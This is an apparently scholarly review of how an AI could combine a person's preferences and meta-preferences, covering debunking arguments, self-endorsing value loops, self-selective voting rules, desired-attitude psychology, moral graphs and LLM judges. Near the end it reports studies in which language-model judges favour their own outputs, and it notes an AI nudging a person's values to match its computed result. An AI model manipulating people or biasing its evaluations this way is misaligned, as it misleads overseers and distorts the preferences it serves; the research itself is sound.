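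The distinction is less clear if the landlord learned his conviction at school, from teachers as sure of themselves as the woman's parents. A designer who discounts everything people learned on authority would discount both. Evolution makes the difficulty worse, since it probably helped shape the woman's care for her friends too. Dale and Saad warn that an AI trained to drop beliefs rooted in tribalism might go on to drop warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. They also worry that an AI could undermine whichever values it chose by seeking out debunking arguments selectively.

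Much of this danger comes from using the argument to remove values altogether, when a common cause is only a reason to ignore the endorsements. If a teacher tells you where baobabs grow and adds that her lessons are always correct, the second claim adds no support to the first, but you may still have good reason to believe her about the trees. In preference synthesis, a value could likewise keep its starting weight and gain nothing from approval that has the same source. The woman's care for her friends would keep its 0.9 and R would keep its 0.1. This has much the same result as Armstrong's ban on self-endorsement, but it gives a reason for the ban and extends it to any endorsement loop whose members share a cause.

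Even if she has thought about her values for years, her approval of them may still depend on her upbringing. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, argues that moral reflection isn't independent of evolution's influence, because it relies on the grasp of moral properties that we had before we began to reflect. If so, careful thought can remove contradictions and factual mistakes, but it can't show that its starting point was right. The argument depends on how far evolution shaped morality. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* finds empirical and theoretical grounds for doubting the evolutionary hypotheses of two leading debunkers, Sharon Street and Richard Joyce. A claim about one person's upbringing is much easier to check than these hypotheses.

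An anti-realist can object that if what is good for the woman depends on her own attitudes, there is no further truth for those attitudes to miss, and the pill is a bad analogy. Street uses her debunking argument to support this kind of view. Dale and Saad reply that this doesn't make values safe from debunking. The claim that morality depends on our attitudes is normally meant to hold whatever our attitudes are, so evolution might have misled us about that claim too.

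They add that a value's origin can count against it by the person's own standards. Suppose the woman learned that her great-grandfather had invented the rule about family days to keep his workers from going to a rival's fair. If she would then stop caring about the rule, even an anti-realist has a reason to give it less weight. But only someone who believes in a moral truth beyond her attitudes can say she is making a mistake if she would keep it anyway.

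### When agreement does add credibility

Coherentists, who hold that beliefs gain justification from fitting together, can accept all this and still object to a ban on all mutual support between beliefs. John Stuart Mill thought that particular generalisations from experience support the principle that nature is uniform, and that this principle then strengthens each of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw this as a continuous exchange of certainty. Archaeologists do something similar when they calibrate radiocarbon dating with objects of known age, and then use radiocarbon dates to check the traditional chronology.

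The value of such agreement depends on how independent the sources are. If a yes-or-no question has an even chance either way and each witness is right 70 per cent of the time, one witness who says yes makes "yes" 70 per cent likely. A second who independently agrees raises the probability to 84 per cent, and a third to 93. Witnesses who merely repeat the first leave it at 70 per cent, however many there are. If there is an even chance that the second witness is copying the first, their agreement raises it to 75 per cent.

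Witnesses who are right only half the time add nothing by agreeing, even if they are completely independent. Agreement can only increase credibility that the separate judgements already have, so each one must deserve some trust on its own.

Values can differ in content without being independent. The woman's tradition has separate rules about food, dress, marriage and money, but she learned all of them from the same parents. A designer who looks at where the rules came from can keep them separate and still count their support for one another as evidence from a single source. The woman's values of honesty and friendship might be independent. Perhaps she came to value honesty after losing a job because of a colleague's lies, and friendship when a neighbour nursed her through an illness. Either lesson could have turned out differently without affecting the other, so if each value now supports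 the other, both deserve a little more weight.

It also matters whether she has adjusted one judgement to fit the other. William Whewell, Mill's contemporary, was most impressed when a theory explained facts that it was never meant to explain. Newton's theory of gravitation came from the motions of the planets, but it also accounted for the slow shift of the equinoxes. Had Newton altered the theory until it gave the right figure for the equinoxes, its success there would have been much weaker evidence. (Mill denied that even a successful prediction could prove a theory true.)

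This is awkward for anyone who relies on long reflection. If a woman spends years revising her values until they fit together, much of their agreement comes from the revising. Her early judgements, made before she tried to reconcile them, may be better evidence than the revised system. To use them, a designer would need a record of what she thought and when, which few people could supply.

### Who chooses the outside standard

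Someone has to decide whether the landlord learned the right things from experience, and how far the woman's judgements are independent. Dale and Saad raise the general problem. A designer who loses confidence in human values might tell an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is. But choosing that standard is itself a value judgement, so an argument that debunks all our value judgements debunks this one too. When Steiner said that people can't be a trusted source for what an AI should do with the far future, a reader made a similar point more bluntly, replying that if we can't trust any human to act, we can't trust anyone to build the AI either, and might as well give up.

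Dai returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*. As an intern in a company's cryptography department, he was assigned to attack a random number generator invented by a confident colleague in another department. He broke it quickly, despite having no experience of such attacks. Cryptographers learn from such failures not to deploy their own inventions without extensive review. Philosophers rarely learn this lesson, because a determined philosopher can keep defending a theory by accepting any strange consequence it has. Dai advises people to keep proposing ideas, but not to build highly consequential systems on one until others have reviewed it thoroughly and agree that it is probably right.

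A commenter asked why inventing your own metaphilosophy would be any better than inventing your own metaethics. Dai answered that people have put much less work into metaphilosophy, so there is more chance of an undiscovered idea that everyone would accept, though he doesn't think the chance is high. Another reader doubted the comparison with cryptography, because cryptographers can fall back on tested algorithms, while no metaethical theory has survived comparable scrutiny. Dai concedes in his post that philosophy has no standard library. If no safe design is available, he wants researchers to say so plainly to company leaders and officials, and he supports a pause in AI development.

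The best answer to the objection is that an outside check only has to be outside the value it is checking. An auditor has employers and prejudices of her own, but her report is still more informative than a company's own statement that its accounts are in order. If a designer thinks R is unfair to the woman's friends, his idea of fairness may be mistaken, but it didn't come from R, and people who don't share it can criticise it. Lewis's rejection of the method with λ at 0 was outside in this sense, and it was right even though it relied on other human judgements about evidence.

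To depend less on any one standard, Dai also suggests looking for a design that turns out acceptably under every plausible position about what values are. This may be impossible in the case he began with. Armstrong expects a vast future to have room for most preferences, because for most of them each extra galaxy matters less than the one before. Under total utilitarianism, each extra galaxy matters just as much. If total utilitarianism is true and only one per cent of the galaxies are used to promote it, about 99 per cent of the attainable value is lost. An acceptable design would therefore have to devote nearly all the galaxies to it, which would be unacceptable under most other positions.

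The reviewers would then have to decide which positions are plausible enough to count, and their agreement needs the same scrutiny as the woman's values. A panel of elders from her tradition would approve of R unanimously, while a panel of the designer's colleagues might unanimously reject it. If those colleagues all went to the same few universities, the designer should count their verdict as fewer independent opinions than the panel has members.

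## Whether preferences can choose the method that combines them

If neither a designer nor a panel of reviewers has clear authority to choose how to combine someone's preferences, perhaps that person could choose. Some people do have preferences about the method. A philosopher might want her higher-level meta-preferences to count for more, while someone who dislikes introspection might want the procedure to ignore all meta-preferences. But one person's preferences about the method can conflict, so the procedure needs some method for combining them before it can act on them.

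### A default method does the counting

Armstrong's first design, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, starts with a default method that averages over every order of the values. Values can then endorse whole methods as well as other values. The default method sets each value's weight in this choice, and each candidate method gets a share according to the endorsements it receives. The final utility function is a weighted mixture of the utility functions that the candidate methods produce.

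Suppose the woman's care for her friends (A) endorses only the method in which endorsements run downwards, which gives A 0.9 of the weight. Her rule that only tradition counts (R) endorses only unlimited rounds, which give R everything. A's final weight is then 0.9 times its weight in the choice of method, and that depends on the default:

| Default method | A's weight in the choice | A's final weight |
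|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Average over both orders | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited rounds | 0 | 0 |

Her preferences about the method are the same in every row. They change the result, but the designer's choice of default changes it more.

Armstrong acknowledges that values in this design can't change how the default method counts. He doubts that many people have strong intuitions about how to resolve such second-level conflicts correctly, and he expects that those who do will mostly want to help a particular object-level value. R fits this description, since it supports unlimited rounds because they help R.

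A designer could try to reduce the default's influence by repeating the choice, using the weights from each result to choose the method again. In the woman's case this would be a mistake. A's weight would first fall to 0.81, then 0.73, then 0.66, and would be below 0.01 after fifty choices. A lost weight at the same rate in the earlier example where it kept nine-tenths of its endorsement and gave R the rest. Endorsing a method has the same effect here as endorsing the weights it produces, so a preference that can choose the method has another way to endorse itself.

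### Preferences about the method and preferences about the result

By 2019 Armstrong had put preferences about the synthesis in a separate category. His procedure combines these first, using the standard method, and then uses the result to adjust how it combines the rest. Suppose someone has a preference of weight 30 for giving simple preferences 50 per cent more weight, and another of weight 10 for giving them no extra weight. If the standard method averages the two by weight, simple preferences get 37.5 per cent more weight. When preferences about the method refer to one another, the procedure works down from the highest level, as it does with ordinary meta-preferences.

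Armstrong also limits these preferences to how the procedure makes the utility function, which rules out preferences about the finished function. They can include "give simple preferences extra weight" but not "the utility function should be simple." The procedure can apply the first before it has produced a utility function. To apply the second, it would need a finished function to inspect, and any correction would produce a new one to inspect.

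Preferences about the result can also give an AI a reason to change the person. In his 2018 post, Armstrong considers an AI that sets a value's weight by predicting how much the person will care about it later. Suppose it expects the weight to be either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and settles on 50. Either way, she will disagree with the AI. If she also wants to agree with the utility function it computes, the AI can satisfy that preference by nudging her towards 50. The urge to reject whatever utility function an AI presents is also a preference about the result, and Armstrong isn't sure how much it matters. If she would object equally to every result, the AI may as well ignore the objection, but if some results would annoy her less than others, it can take that into account.

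The distinction between method and result is easy to get around, though. "Multiply the weight of whatever tradition approves by a thousand" is an instruction about the method. With starting weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for R, it gives R 99 per cent of the total. The designer therefore has to limit how much preferences about the method can change it, or check what each preference would do to the result, which the distinction was supposed to make unnecessary.

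Armstrong suggests that designers still use a few preferences about the result as tests of the finished utility function. He warns designers to keep their own wishes about the result separate from the person's, and to notice when they are overriding hers. He thinks some overriding may be inevitable, because most people have never thought much about preference synthesis.

The 2019 design leaves the designer to choose the standard method, the order of the levels, the line between method and result, and the final tests. In a later post, *Toy model 6 rationality and partial preferences*, Armstrong considers adding rationality to this list. He had left rationality to people's preferences about the synthesis, but now thought that making it an explicit part of the process might help. For example, the AI could explain a contradiction to the person and let her decide, although her answer might depend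 on the wording. A commenter on another of his posts, *A theory of human values*, argued that people have to hand over control at some point to a framework or a procedure for reflection that they specified in advance.

### Voting rules that choose themselves

A designer who has to supply a default could make it less arbitrary by using a method that would choose itself. Economists have studied this requirement for voting rules, and Koray (2000) proved in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* that hardly any rule can meet it in every case.

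A social choice function is a rule that takes every voter's ranking of the options and picks one option. Koray assumes that voters care only about outcomes, so each voter ranks the available rules by what they would pick. A rule is self-selective for a given set of voter rankings and rival rules if it picks itself when applied to the voters' rankings of the rules. Voters are indifferent between rules that pick the same option, so the rule only has to pick itself under at least one way of breaking these ties. A rule is universally self-selective if it is self-selective for every set of voter rankings and every finite set of rival rules.

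The theorem concerns rules that are unanimous (they pick any option that every voter ranks first) and neutral (the names of the options make no difference). When there can be three or more options, such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning it always picks one particular voter's favourite.

Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give an example in which the Borda count fails the test. With five options, the Borda count gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second place, and so on down to zero. Three voters have these rankings:

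| Place | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | a | e |
| Second | b | b |
| Third | c | c |
| Fourth | d | d |
| Fifth | e | a |

Option b wins with 9 points, ahead of a with 8. Suppose the only rival rule is a dictatorship of voter 1, which would pick a. Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, so they prefer the dictatorship to the Borda count, and voter 3 prefers the Borda count. If the Borda count is used to choose between these two rules, each first place is worth one point, so the dictatorship wins by 2 to 1.

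Option b won because voter 3 put a three places below it, with c and d in between. When the voters rank the two rules, c and d are gone, so the size of that gap no longer counts. A universally self-selective rule can't depend on options that lose in this way. For any group of options that includes the rule's winner, each other option has a rival rule that picks it. The voters rank the rule and its rivals exactly as they rank the options those rules pick, so a rule that picks itself must also pick the same winner from the smaller group. This requirement is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, and Koray reaches the dictatorship result through that connection.

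A rule can choose itself much more easily in a single case. Koray and Slinko describe 19 voters and four options for which four well-known kinds of rule each pick a different option. Plurality voting picks the option with the most first places, a runoff between the top two picks another, the Borda count picks a third, and any rule that elects the option that beats every other head to head picks the fourth. All four rules choose themselves in this case, so if the voters agreed to adopt whichever rule chose itself, they would still have to decide among the four.

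Koray and Slinko also try a weaker requirement, in which a rule only has to beat efficient rivals. An efficient rule never picks an option if there is another that every voter prefers. With three or more voters and a sufficiently varied set of rivals, the only efficient rules that pass are dictatorships and rules that pick whichever efficient option one particular voter likes least. They point out that the second kind takes account of everyone's opinion and gives nobody an unfair advantage. But it would be a strange way to combine one person's preferences, since it would single out one preference and always satisfy it as little as efficiency allowed.

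### Rules that survive a vote

Barbera and Jackson, in *Choosing How to Choose* (2000; final version 2004), require less. They ask only whether a rule already in force would survive a vote taken under that rule. They trace the question to Buchanan and Tullock (1962), who pointed out that a society needs a rule for choosing its decision rules.

In their model, voters choose between the status quo and a change, and a rule is the number of votes, s, that a change needs to pass. Voters don't yet know whether they will want a change when it is proposed, but each knows the probability that he or she will. A voter's expected satisfaction under a rule is the probability of getting the outcome he or she turns out to prefer. A rule is self-stable if, for every other rule, fewer than s voters would prefer that rule to the current one.

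For example, suppose that three of five voters want change half the time and the other two want it a tenth of the time, all independently. Barbera and Jackson's formula gives these levels of expected satisfaction:

| Votes needed for change | Each of the three | Each of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.501 | 0.901 |

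Only the rule that needs four votes is self-stable. Majority rule, which needs three, isn't, because the three voters who often want change would prefer a two-vote rule and have enough votes to adopt it. A two-vote rule isn't self-stable either, because the two cautious voters can use it to raise the threshold again. Everyone would prefer a two-vote rule to a one-vote rule, and a four-vote rule to one that needs all five votes.

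Three of the five voters prefer majority rule to the four-vote rule, but they are one vote short of replacing it. The four-vote rule therefore survives, even though it gives lower average satisfaction than majority rule (0.68 compared with 0.71). Barbera and Jackson say they aim to explain which rules last, not which are better.

A society can protect majority rule by using a different threshold for changing the rules. If these five voters need three votes for ordinary decisions and four to change that number, majority rule survives, because only three voters want to replace it with a two-vote rule. But the same protection would also preserve a two-vote or four-vote rule for ordinary decisions.

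Barbera and Jackson prove that every society in their model has at least one self-stable pair of rules, but that many have none in which the two rules are the same. Their real example of an unstable pair comes from California, where school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote until 2000, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 per cent voted to lower it to 55 per cent.

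The amendment rule has a role like that of Armstrong's default method. If the default is hard enough to replace, it will survive whether or not the person's preferences favour it, so its survival is weak evidence that she approves of it. Someone also has to choose the amendment rule. Barbera and Jackson mention that a third rule could govern changes to the amendment rule, with further rules above that.

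### From many voters to one person

Koray's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, whereas preference synthesis also uses the strength of preferences. This makes it much easier for a method to choose itself. Suppose every preference scores a method by the outcome it picks. A weighted sum then ranks methods exactly as it ranks their outcomes. Since the weighted sum picks the outcome with the highest total, no other method can score higher.

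However, this is true of any weights. In the bacon example, weights of 40 for bacon and 60 for slimness favoured eating bacon at weekends, while weights of 20 and 80 favoured giving it up, and each set would choose itself over the other. The same is true of the weights the woman has after unlimited rounds and those she has under a cap, so requiring a method to choose itself doesn't help her decide between them.

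A weighted sum can also fail the test if the procedure rescales the scores to fit the available options. Armstrong's 2018 post leaves open how to put different preferences on a common scale. One simple way is to give each preference's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. With weights of 40 for bacon and 60 for slimness, weekend bacon still wins when all three plans are available. But suppose the only rival method would pick no bacon at all. Between those two outcomes, weekend bacon is best for the bacon preference and worst for slimness, so it gets 40 and no bacon gets 60. The method therefore scores its rival above itself, for much the same reason as the Borda count did. Fixed scores avoid this, but the designer then has to justify the scale.

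The assumption that voters care only about outcomes may not hold for people either. Koray and Slinko discuss work by Houy in which voters judge rules on their own merits, so someone might oppose a dictatorship even if it would benefit him. Similarly, a woman might want her considered views to count for more because she thinks that is the right way to live, whatever an AI would do for her as a result. A test based only on outcomes would miss this preference, but it would work better for R's support for unlimited rounds, which depends on the outcome.

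The voting models also start with a given set of voters. Barbera and Jackson's rules count each voter once, so if a procedure recorded one preference as three, it would get three votes. Dictatorship also means something different within one person. Letting one preference decide everything is bad for the woman if an AI then ignores most of what she cares about, but it isn't unfair to the other preferences, since they are not people with rights.

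### Infinite hierarchies

Some economists model the whole infinite sequence of preferences about preferences instead of choosing where it should stop. Pivato starts from the idea that someone with no choice about her preferences isn't fully autonomous. If she chooses them using second-order preferences, she must be able to choose those too, and so on. This is the same regress that troubled Frankfurt's account, though Frankfurt started from a different idea.

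The simplest model gives an agent one ranking of outcomes, another of possible rankings of outcomes, and so on. Pivato objects that a rational agent evaluates her whole situation rather than separate parts of it. For example, a man choosing between a taste for scotch and a taste for bourbon might rank liking and drinking scotch first, liking and drinking bourbon second, liking bourbon but drinking scotch third, and liking scotch but drinking bourbon last. Separate rankings of tastes and drinks can't express this, because the better drink depends on the taste, so he has to rank combinations of the two.

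The recursive preference structures described earlier provide such rankings at every level at once, because each type of person in them ranks combinations of a type and an outcome. But the universal structure that Pivato proved to exist contains hierarchies that disagree completely. Suppose there are two drinks and two types of person, a scotch lover and a bourbon lover, which gives four combinations to rank. If each type prefers its own drink as long as it keeps its taste, it can rank the combinations in 12 ways without ties, so there are 12 × 12 = 144 possible structures. In some, both types want to stay as they are, while in others each would rather be the other type, or both would rather be scotch lovers. All 144 are coherent, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them as a description of a particular man or as advice for him.

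This work belongs to a tradition that Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis (2025) trace to papers by Vassilakis in 1989 and Lipman in 1991, which gave conditions under which a universal space of choices exists for a single decision maker facing such a regress. Vassilakis later obtained that space as a fixed point, meaning that it already contains every further level one might add. This differs from a stable set of weights, and such a space can still include people whose weights never settle.

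Even if a person's hierarchy is well defined, her choices may not reveal how strong her meta-preferences are. Hayashi (2024), in *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, considers someone who wants to acquire a taste for complex music. If she doesn't like it now, it is unclear why she should pay to become someone who listens to it, and if she already likes it, she has nothing to acquire. Hayashi answers that the person's present self cares about her future self's welfare and judges that a life with the new taste would be happier.

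Hayashi shows that an observer can't separate two parts of this judgement. The person might expect a music lover's welfare to be 10 and count it at face value, or expect it to be 5 and count it double. She would pay the same amount for lessons either way. An AI that had to weigh her future enjoyment of music against her other preferences would need to know which was true, but it couldn't learn this from her choices.

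Hayashi's model avoids an infinite regress by having a last period, in which the person has preferences only about what she consumes. In each earlier period, she chooses the preferences she will have in the next one. Her preferences in the first period therefore shape all the later ones, and the model takes those first preferences as given.

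## Whether self-endorsing loops occur in people and in AI systems

In Hayashi's model, a person simply chooses the preferences she will have next. Real people can't do that, but many would like to. Psychologists have measured how many, and whether wanting to has any effect.

### How many people want different preferences

In *On the pursuit of desired attitudes*, DeMarree, Clark and colleagues (2017) call the attitude a person wishes they held a "desired attitude", and identify it with Frankfurt's second-order desires. They typically ask people to rate a topic several times, once for the attitude they have and again for the one they would like or feel they ought to have. The instructions tell people that their answers may well be the same, which makes them less likely to invent a difference.

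*Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies* (Wheeler and DeMarree, 2019) brings together results on brands, public figures, habits and political issues. For a typical topic, nearly half of people want a different attitude from the one they have. The share ranges from 16 per cent for nudity to 77 per cent for college students' attitudes to exams.

Many of the differences between the attitudes people have and the ones they want are small. DeMarree and colleagues asked 163 students about the death penalty, and 97 wanted a different attitude, but the average gap across all 163 was only 0.77 on a scale from −4 to 4. Answers also depend on how researchers ask. Researchers sometimes ask people directly whether they want a different attitude, and then how different. When DeMarree and colleagues put both kinds of question to the same 105 students, the answers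 didn't match well. A procedure that needs a number for each meta-preference would have to choose one kind of question.

An AI also needs to know more than which attitude a person wants to have. A dieter who wishes she liked broccoli doesn't necessarily want her present dislike of it ignored at dinner. The scales record which attitude she wants, but not how much her present one should count.

### Higher levels, feelings and company

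These studies stop at the second level. Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues (2021), in *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously*, come closer to a third. They asked 240 adults in the United Kingdom how well they recognised themselves in 32 statements, half favouring self-control and half favouring spontaneity. One statement was "I wish I felt less bad about lazing around." The guilt opposes the desire to laze around, and the wish opposes the guilt, as when the smoker wanted to stop being so hard on himself.

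Participants favoured spontaneity about as often and as strongly as self-control. Most thought people should plan far ahead and keep to their plans, but also saw nothing wrong with an occasional small indulgence. A designer who assumed people always side with their long-term goals would misjudge many of them.

The answers were fairly stable. Before the statements, half of the participants recalled a meal they had enjoyed and the other half recalled an effort that had been good for their health, but the recall task made no significant difference to the answers overall. This is mildly encouraging for measuring meta-preferences with short questions.

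But recognising yourself in a ready-made statement doesn't show that you held the preference before you read it, and these studies don't measure how many levels of preference people have unprompted. People can often answer "why?" many times in a row about something they value, but most of their answers are reasons or causes, not higher-level preferences. A woman can say that she values honesty because she once lost a job over a lie, without having any view on how much that reason should count. The evidence supports two levels in many people and a third in some situations, so it gives little reason to build a procedure with ten.

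People also do not always apply the levels of preference they have. Grubiak and colleagues describe a study by Hofmann and others in which 205 people carried a phone for a week and reported their current desires when it rang. They reported 7,827 desires, 47 per cent of which conflicted with a personal goal. Having other people present did not significantly change how strong a desire felt or how much it seemed to conflict with a goal, but it made people more likely to try to resist the desires that conflicted most. A person with the same preferences and meta-preferences on two evenings could therefore behave differently depending on whether other people were present.

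In a similar study by Delaney and Lades, 142 people reconstructed the previous day. They had not tried to resist 44 per cent of the desires that conflicted with their goals. Some may have decided that spontaneity mattered more, and others may have followed the stronger feeling. This result fits the idea that people often settle conflicts by feeling and social cues, but the study recorded what people did, not how they decided.

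People judging someone else's conflicting desires don't always side with the higher-level one either. After his two heroin cases, Knobe describes a student who is strongly drawn to one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she should study another. He reports that most people see the unreflective pull as more truly hers, though he gives no figures. If he is right, a synthesis that always gave the reflective desire more weight would follow a philosophical theory that most people don't share.

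### Whether wanting a preference strengthens it

A self-endorsing loop could occur in a person only if their meta-preferences change their other preferences. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* treats whether this happens as a question for experiment, and there is now some evidence that it does.

DeMarree and colleagues asked 105 students about their actual and desired attitudes on ten topics, including abortion, exercise and Hillary Clinton, and then how much they would like to read articles for and against each. The attitude students wanted to have was about twice as strong a predictor as their actual attitude of which side they would rather read. In the death-penalty study, students read two invented research reports, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. Among students strongly committed to their desired attitude, those who wanted to favour the death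 penalty more found the first report more credible. Less committed students showed no such pattern. This result is somewhat fragile, since it lost statistical significance when the researchers dropped one related term from the analysis.

People can also change the thing they want to like. In another of the experiments, students asked for more sweetener and creamer in their coffee if they wanted to like coffee more than they did.

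Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, gave people no opportunity to find new information or alter the object. In their first experiment, 324 students in Canada and 700 in the United States read an interview with a fictional politician and listed good and bad things about her. They then learned whether her politics matched their own, and rated both how they felt about her and how they wanted to feel. After reviewing their earlier thoughts, they rated her again. Across five datasets, the attitude people wanted predicted how their actual attitude later changed.

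This is close to what happens in a round of endorsement, where a meta-preference changes the strength of another preference without new evidence. It also creates a risk of counting the same preference twice. Suppose a woman wants to like a politician from her own party, and after a while she does. An AI that measured her preferences then would find both the liking and the wish to like the politician, and might treat them as two preferences that support each other, even though the wish produced the liking.

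This is still not a full loop, because the new liking would also have to strengthen the wish that produced it. The first experiment can't show whether that happened, because it measured desired attitudes only once. The effects are also modest. Across the four earlier studies by DeMarree and colleagues, the average correlation between desired attitudes and steps towards them was 0.19, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

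Some things that limit self-endorsement in people are also missing from the endorsement matrix. Wheeler and DeMarree describe someone who loves cheese and cares about animals, and so has two reasons to want to like a vegan cheese. If it tastes bad, she still dislikes it. In the matrix, two values that both endorsed a third would raise its weight, with no experience like taste to prevent it. A liberal Catholic has a different problem, because whatever she thinks about legal abortion, either her politics or her religion may make her want to think something else. She could keep moving between the two views, much as the weights of spontaneity and discipline did, or keep her current view and feel uneasy.

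### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a synthesis method on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The method combines many people's values instead of one person's preferences, but it uses PageRank to score those values by their relations to one another, so similar loops could form.

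Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. An interviewer built on GPT-4 asked what a good answer should take into account. If a participant replied with a slogan, it asked about choices the person had made and what had mattered in them. The result was a "values card", which briefly describes a value and lists what to pay attention to when choosing by it. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder."

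Participants then judged whether some values were wiser than others. A value counted as wiser than another if a person who had learned to choose by it no longer needed the other, for instance because it clarified what was important about the other or balanced it against something else. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second. PageRank then scored the values, treating the arrows as links.

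The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. When the researchers showed participants where their own value was in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89 per cent called its position fair.

One result also suggested that the scoring could find expertise. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had considered or had an abortion. As more judgements came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank scores, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. Defenders of circular scoring would hope for this sort of result, but it concerns only one value in one scenario.

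The judgements in a moral graph come from people, whereas those in the endorsement matrix come from the values themselves. A moral graph also doesn't allow a value to be wiser than itself, so the woman's rule that only tradition counts would get no credit for endorsing itself. Someone would have to read a story about a person adopting the rule and agree that the person had become wiser.

### Whether a closed group could win

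Values can still support each other in a circle. Participants judge each story separately, so they might be convinced both by a story about moving from tact to honesty and by another about moving from honesty to tact. Suppose a graph has four values, K, L, M and N, with arrows from K to L, from L to M, and in both directions between M and N. The scores below use Google's original damping factor of 0.85 and the usual convention that a value with no outgoing arrow shares its score equally among all four.

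| Value | Circle kept | Circle's arrows ignored |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| L | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| M | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| N | 0.43 | 0.16 |

With the circle, N comes a close second. Without it, N ties for last place, because only M supported it.

Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle in their graph and ignored the arrows that formed it. That works for a single cycle, and resembles Armstrong's ban on self-endorsement extended to groups. But they say their process has no general way to handle cycles. They expect cycles to appear where a question is really about power and no value can balance the two sides, and they suggest giving each side its own model or using another method, such as voting.

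A group could also win without a cycle, because values at the end of a chain of arrows tend to score highly. A value may end a chain because nobody found anything wiser, or because nobody judged a story about moving on from it. With 85 values there are 7,140 possible arrows, even before counting different contexts, so 100 arrows leave most comparisons unsettled.

The choice of voters matters too. The system showed each participant the three stories closest in theme to their own value. Five hundred participants judging three stories each gives 1,500 judgements, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 arrows. People who care about tradition would mostly see stories about values like theirs, so a small minority of the sample could be a majority of those judging a particular arrow. If they consistently favoured their own values, those values could form a closed group.

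Klingefjord and colleagues didn't test whether a group could deliberately manipulate a moral graph, and they leave that question to later work. In their robustness check, participants whose opening messages were ideological felt as well represented as anyone else. There seems to be no published experiment in which a group tries to take over a moral graph. Researchers could run one fairly easily by adding simulated participants who always judge the group's values wiser and measuring how many are needed for the takeover to succeed.

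In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper with three of the same authors, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) move away from preferences altogether. They argue that AI systems and the institutions around them need to be jointly aligned with people's values. They don't think meta-preferences can fix preference-based models, because deciding which preferences to discount always relies on a judgement about what is good for people, and the preferences don't contain that judgement. They propose "thick models of value", which record how values are structured and what justifies them. One of their examples is the lists of things to attend to that values cards use.

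A thick model could record reasons that the endorsement matrix leaves out. For example, it could record that a woman respects tradition because it has held her family together, and distinguish this from a rule that is supreme only by its own terms. But it wouldn't remove circles. Edelman and colleagues note that many philosophers expect values to support one another in networks, as when integrity requires both honesty and courage. Someone would still have to decide which reasons justify extra weight. The paper describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

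### Models that judge themselves

GPT-4 helped build the moral graph by interviewing the participants, writing their cards, grouping similar values and writing the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that its biases could affect the result, and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway participants. They also hope that a far more capable AI could one day add its own values and arrows for people to check. If the same model proposed a value and wrote the story in its favour, the two would not be independent support for that value.

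Models tend to favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. The models rated their own summaries higher than human readers did. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others about 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own work better, the models' preference for it grew in proportion.

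Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used more than 5,000 answers with human ratings to separate this bias from real differences in quality. Two of the nine models they tested as judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers higher than the quality justified, and also favoured other models from the same company. Favouring models from the same company is closer to an endorsement loop, since banning models from judging their own answers wouldn't stop it.

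Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model often gives the best answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested models on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming problems with known answers. Stronger models were mostly right when they preferred their own answers. But when their own answer was wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer it anyway. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency. A synthesis of preferences has no answer key, so it couldn't use this method to separate justified self-preference from bias. The models in these studies are older than today's, and the size of the bias may have changed.

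A judge that favours itself gains from doing so only if its verdicts affect what happens next, as they do when developers train a model on its own judgements. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a version of Meta's Llama 2 write several answers to each prompt, score them and train on those scores. The new model became the judge for the next round. On a standard test, the model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.9 per cent of the time at first, 15.4 per cent after one round of this training and 20.4 per cent after two.

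This is the closest of these experiments to repeated rounds of endorsement, because the traits a judge favours become more common in the next judge. The improvement suggests that such a loop can do some good, at least for a while. But the answers also more than doubled in length, and another language model decided which answers won, so part of the gain may reflect the two judges' shared preference for long answers. Two rounds are too few to show whether the process would settle, or where. Chang and colleagues' secret-word experiment was a more direct test of a group that favoured itself, but its judges ranked one another without training on the results.

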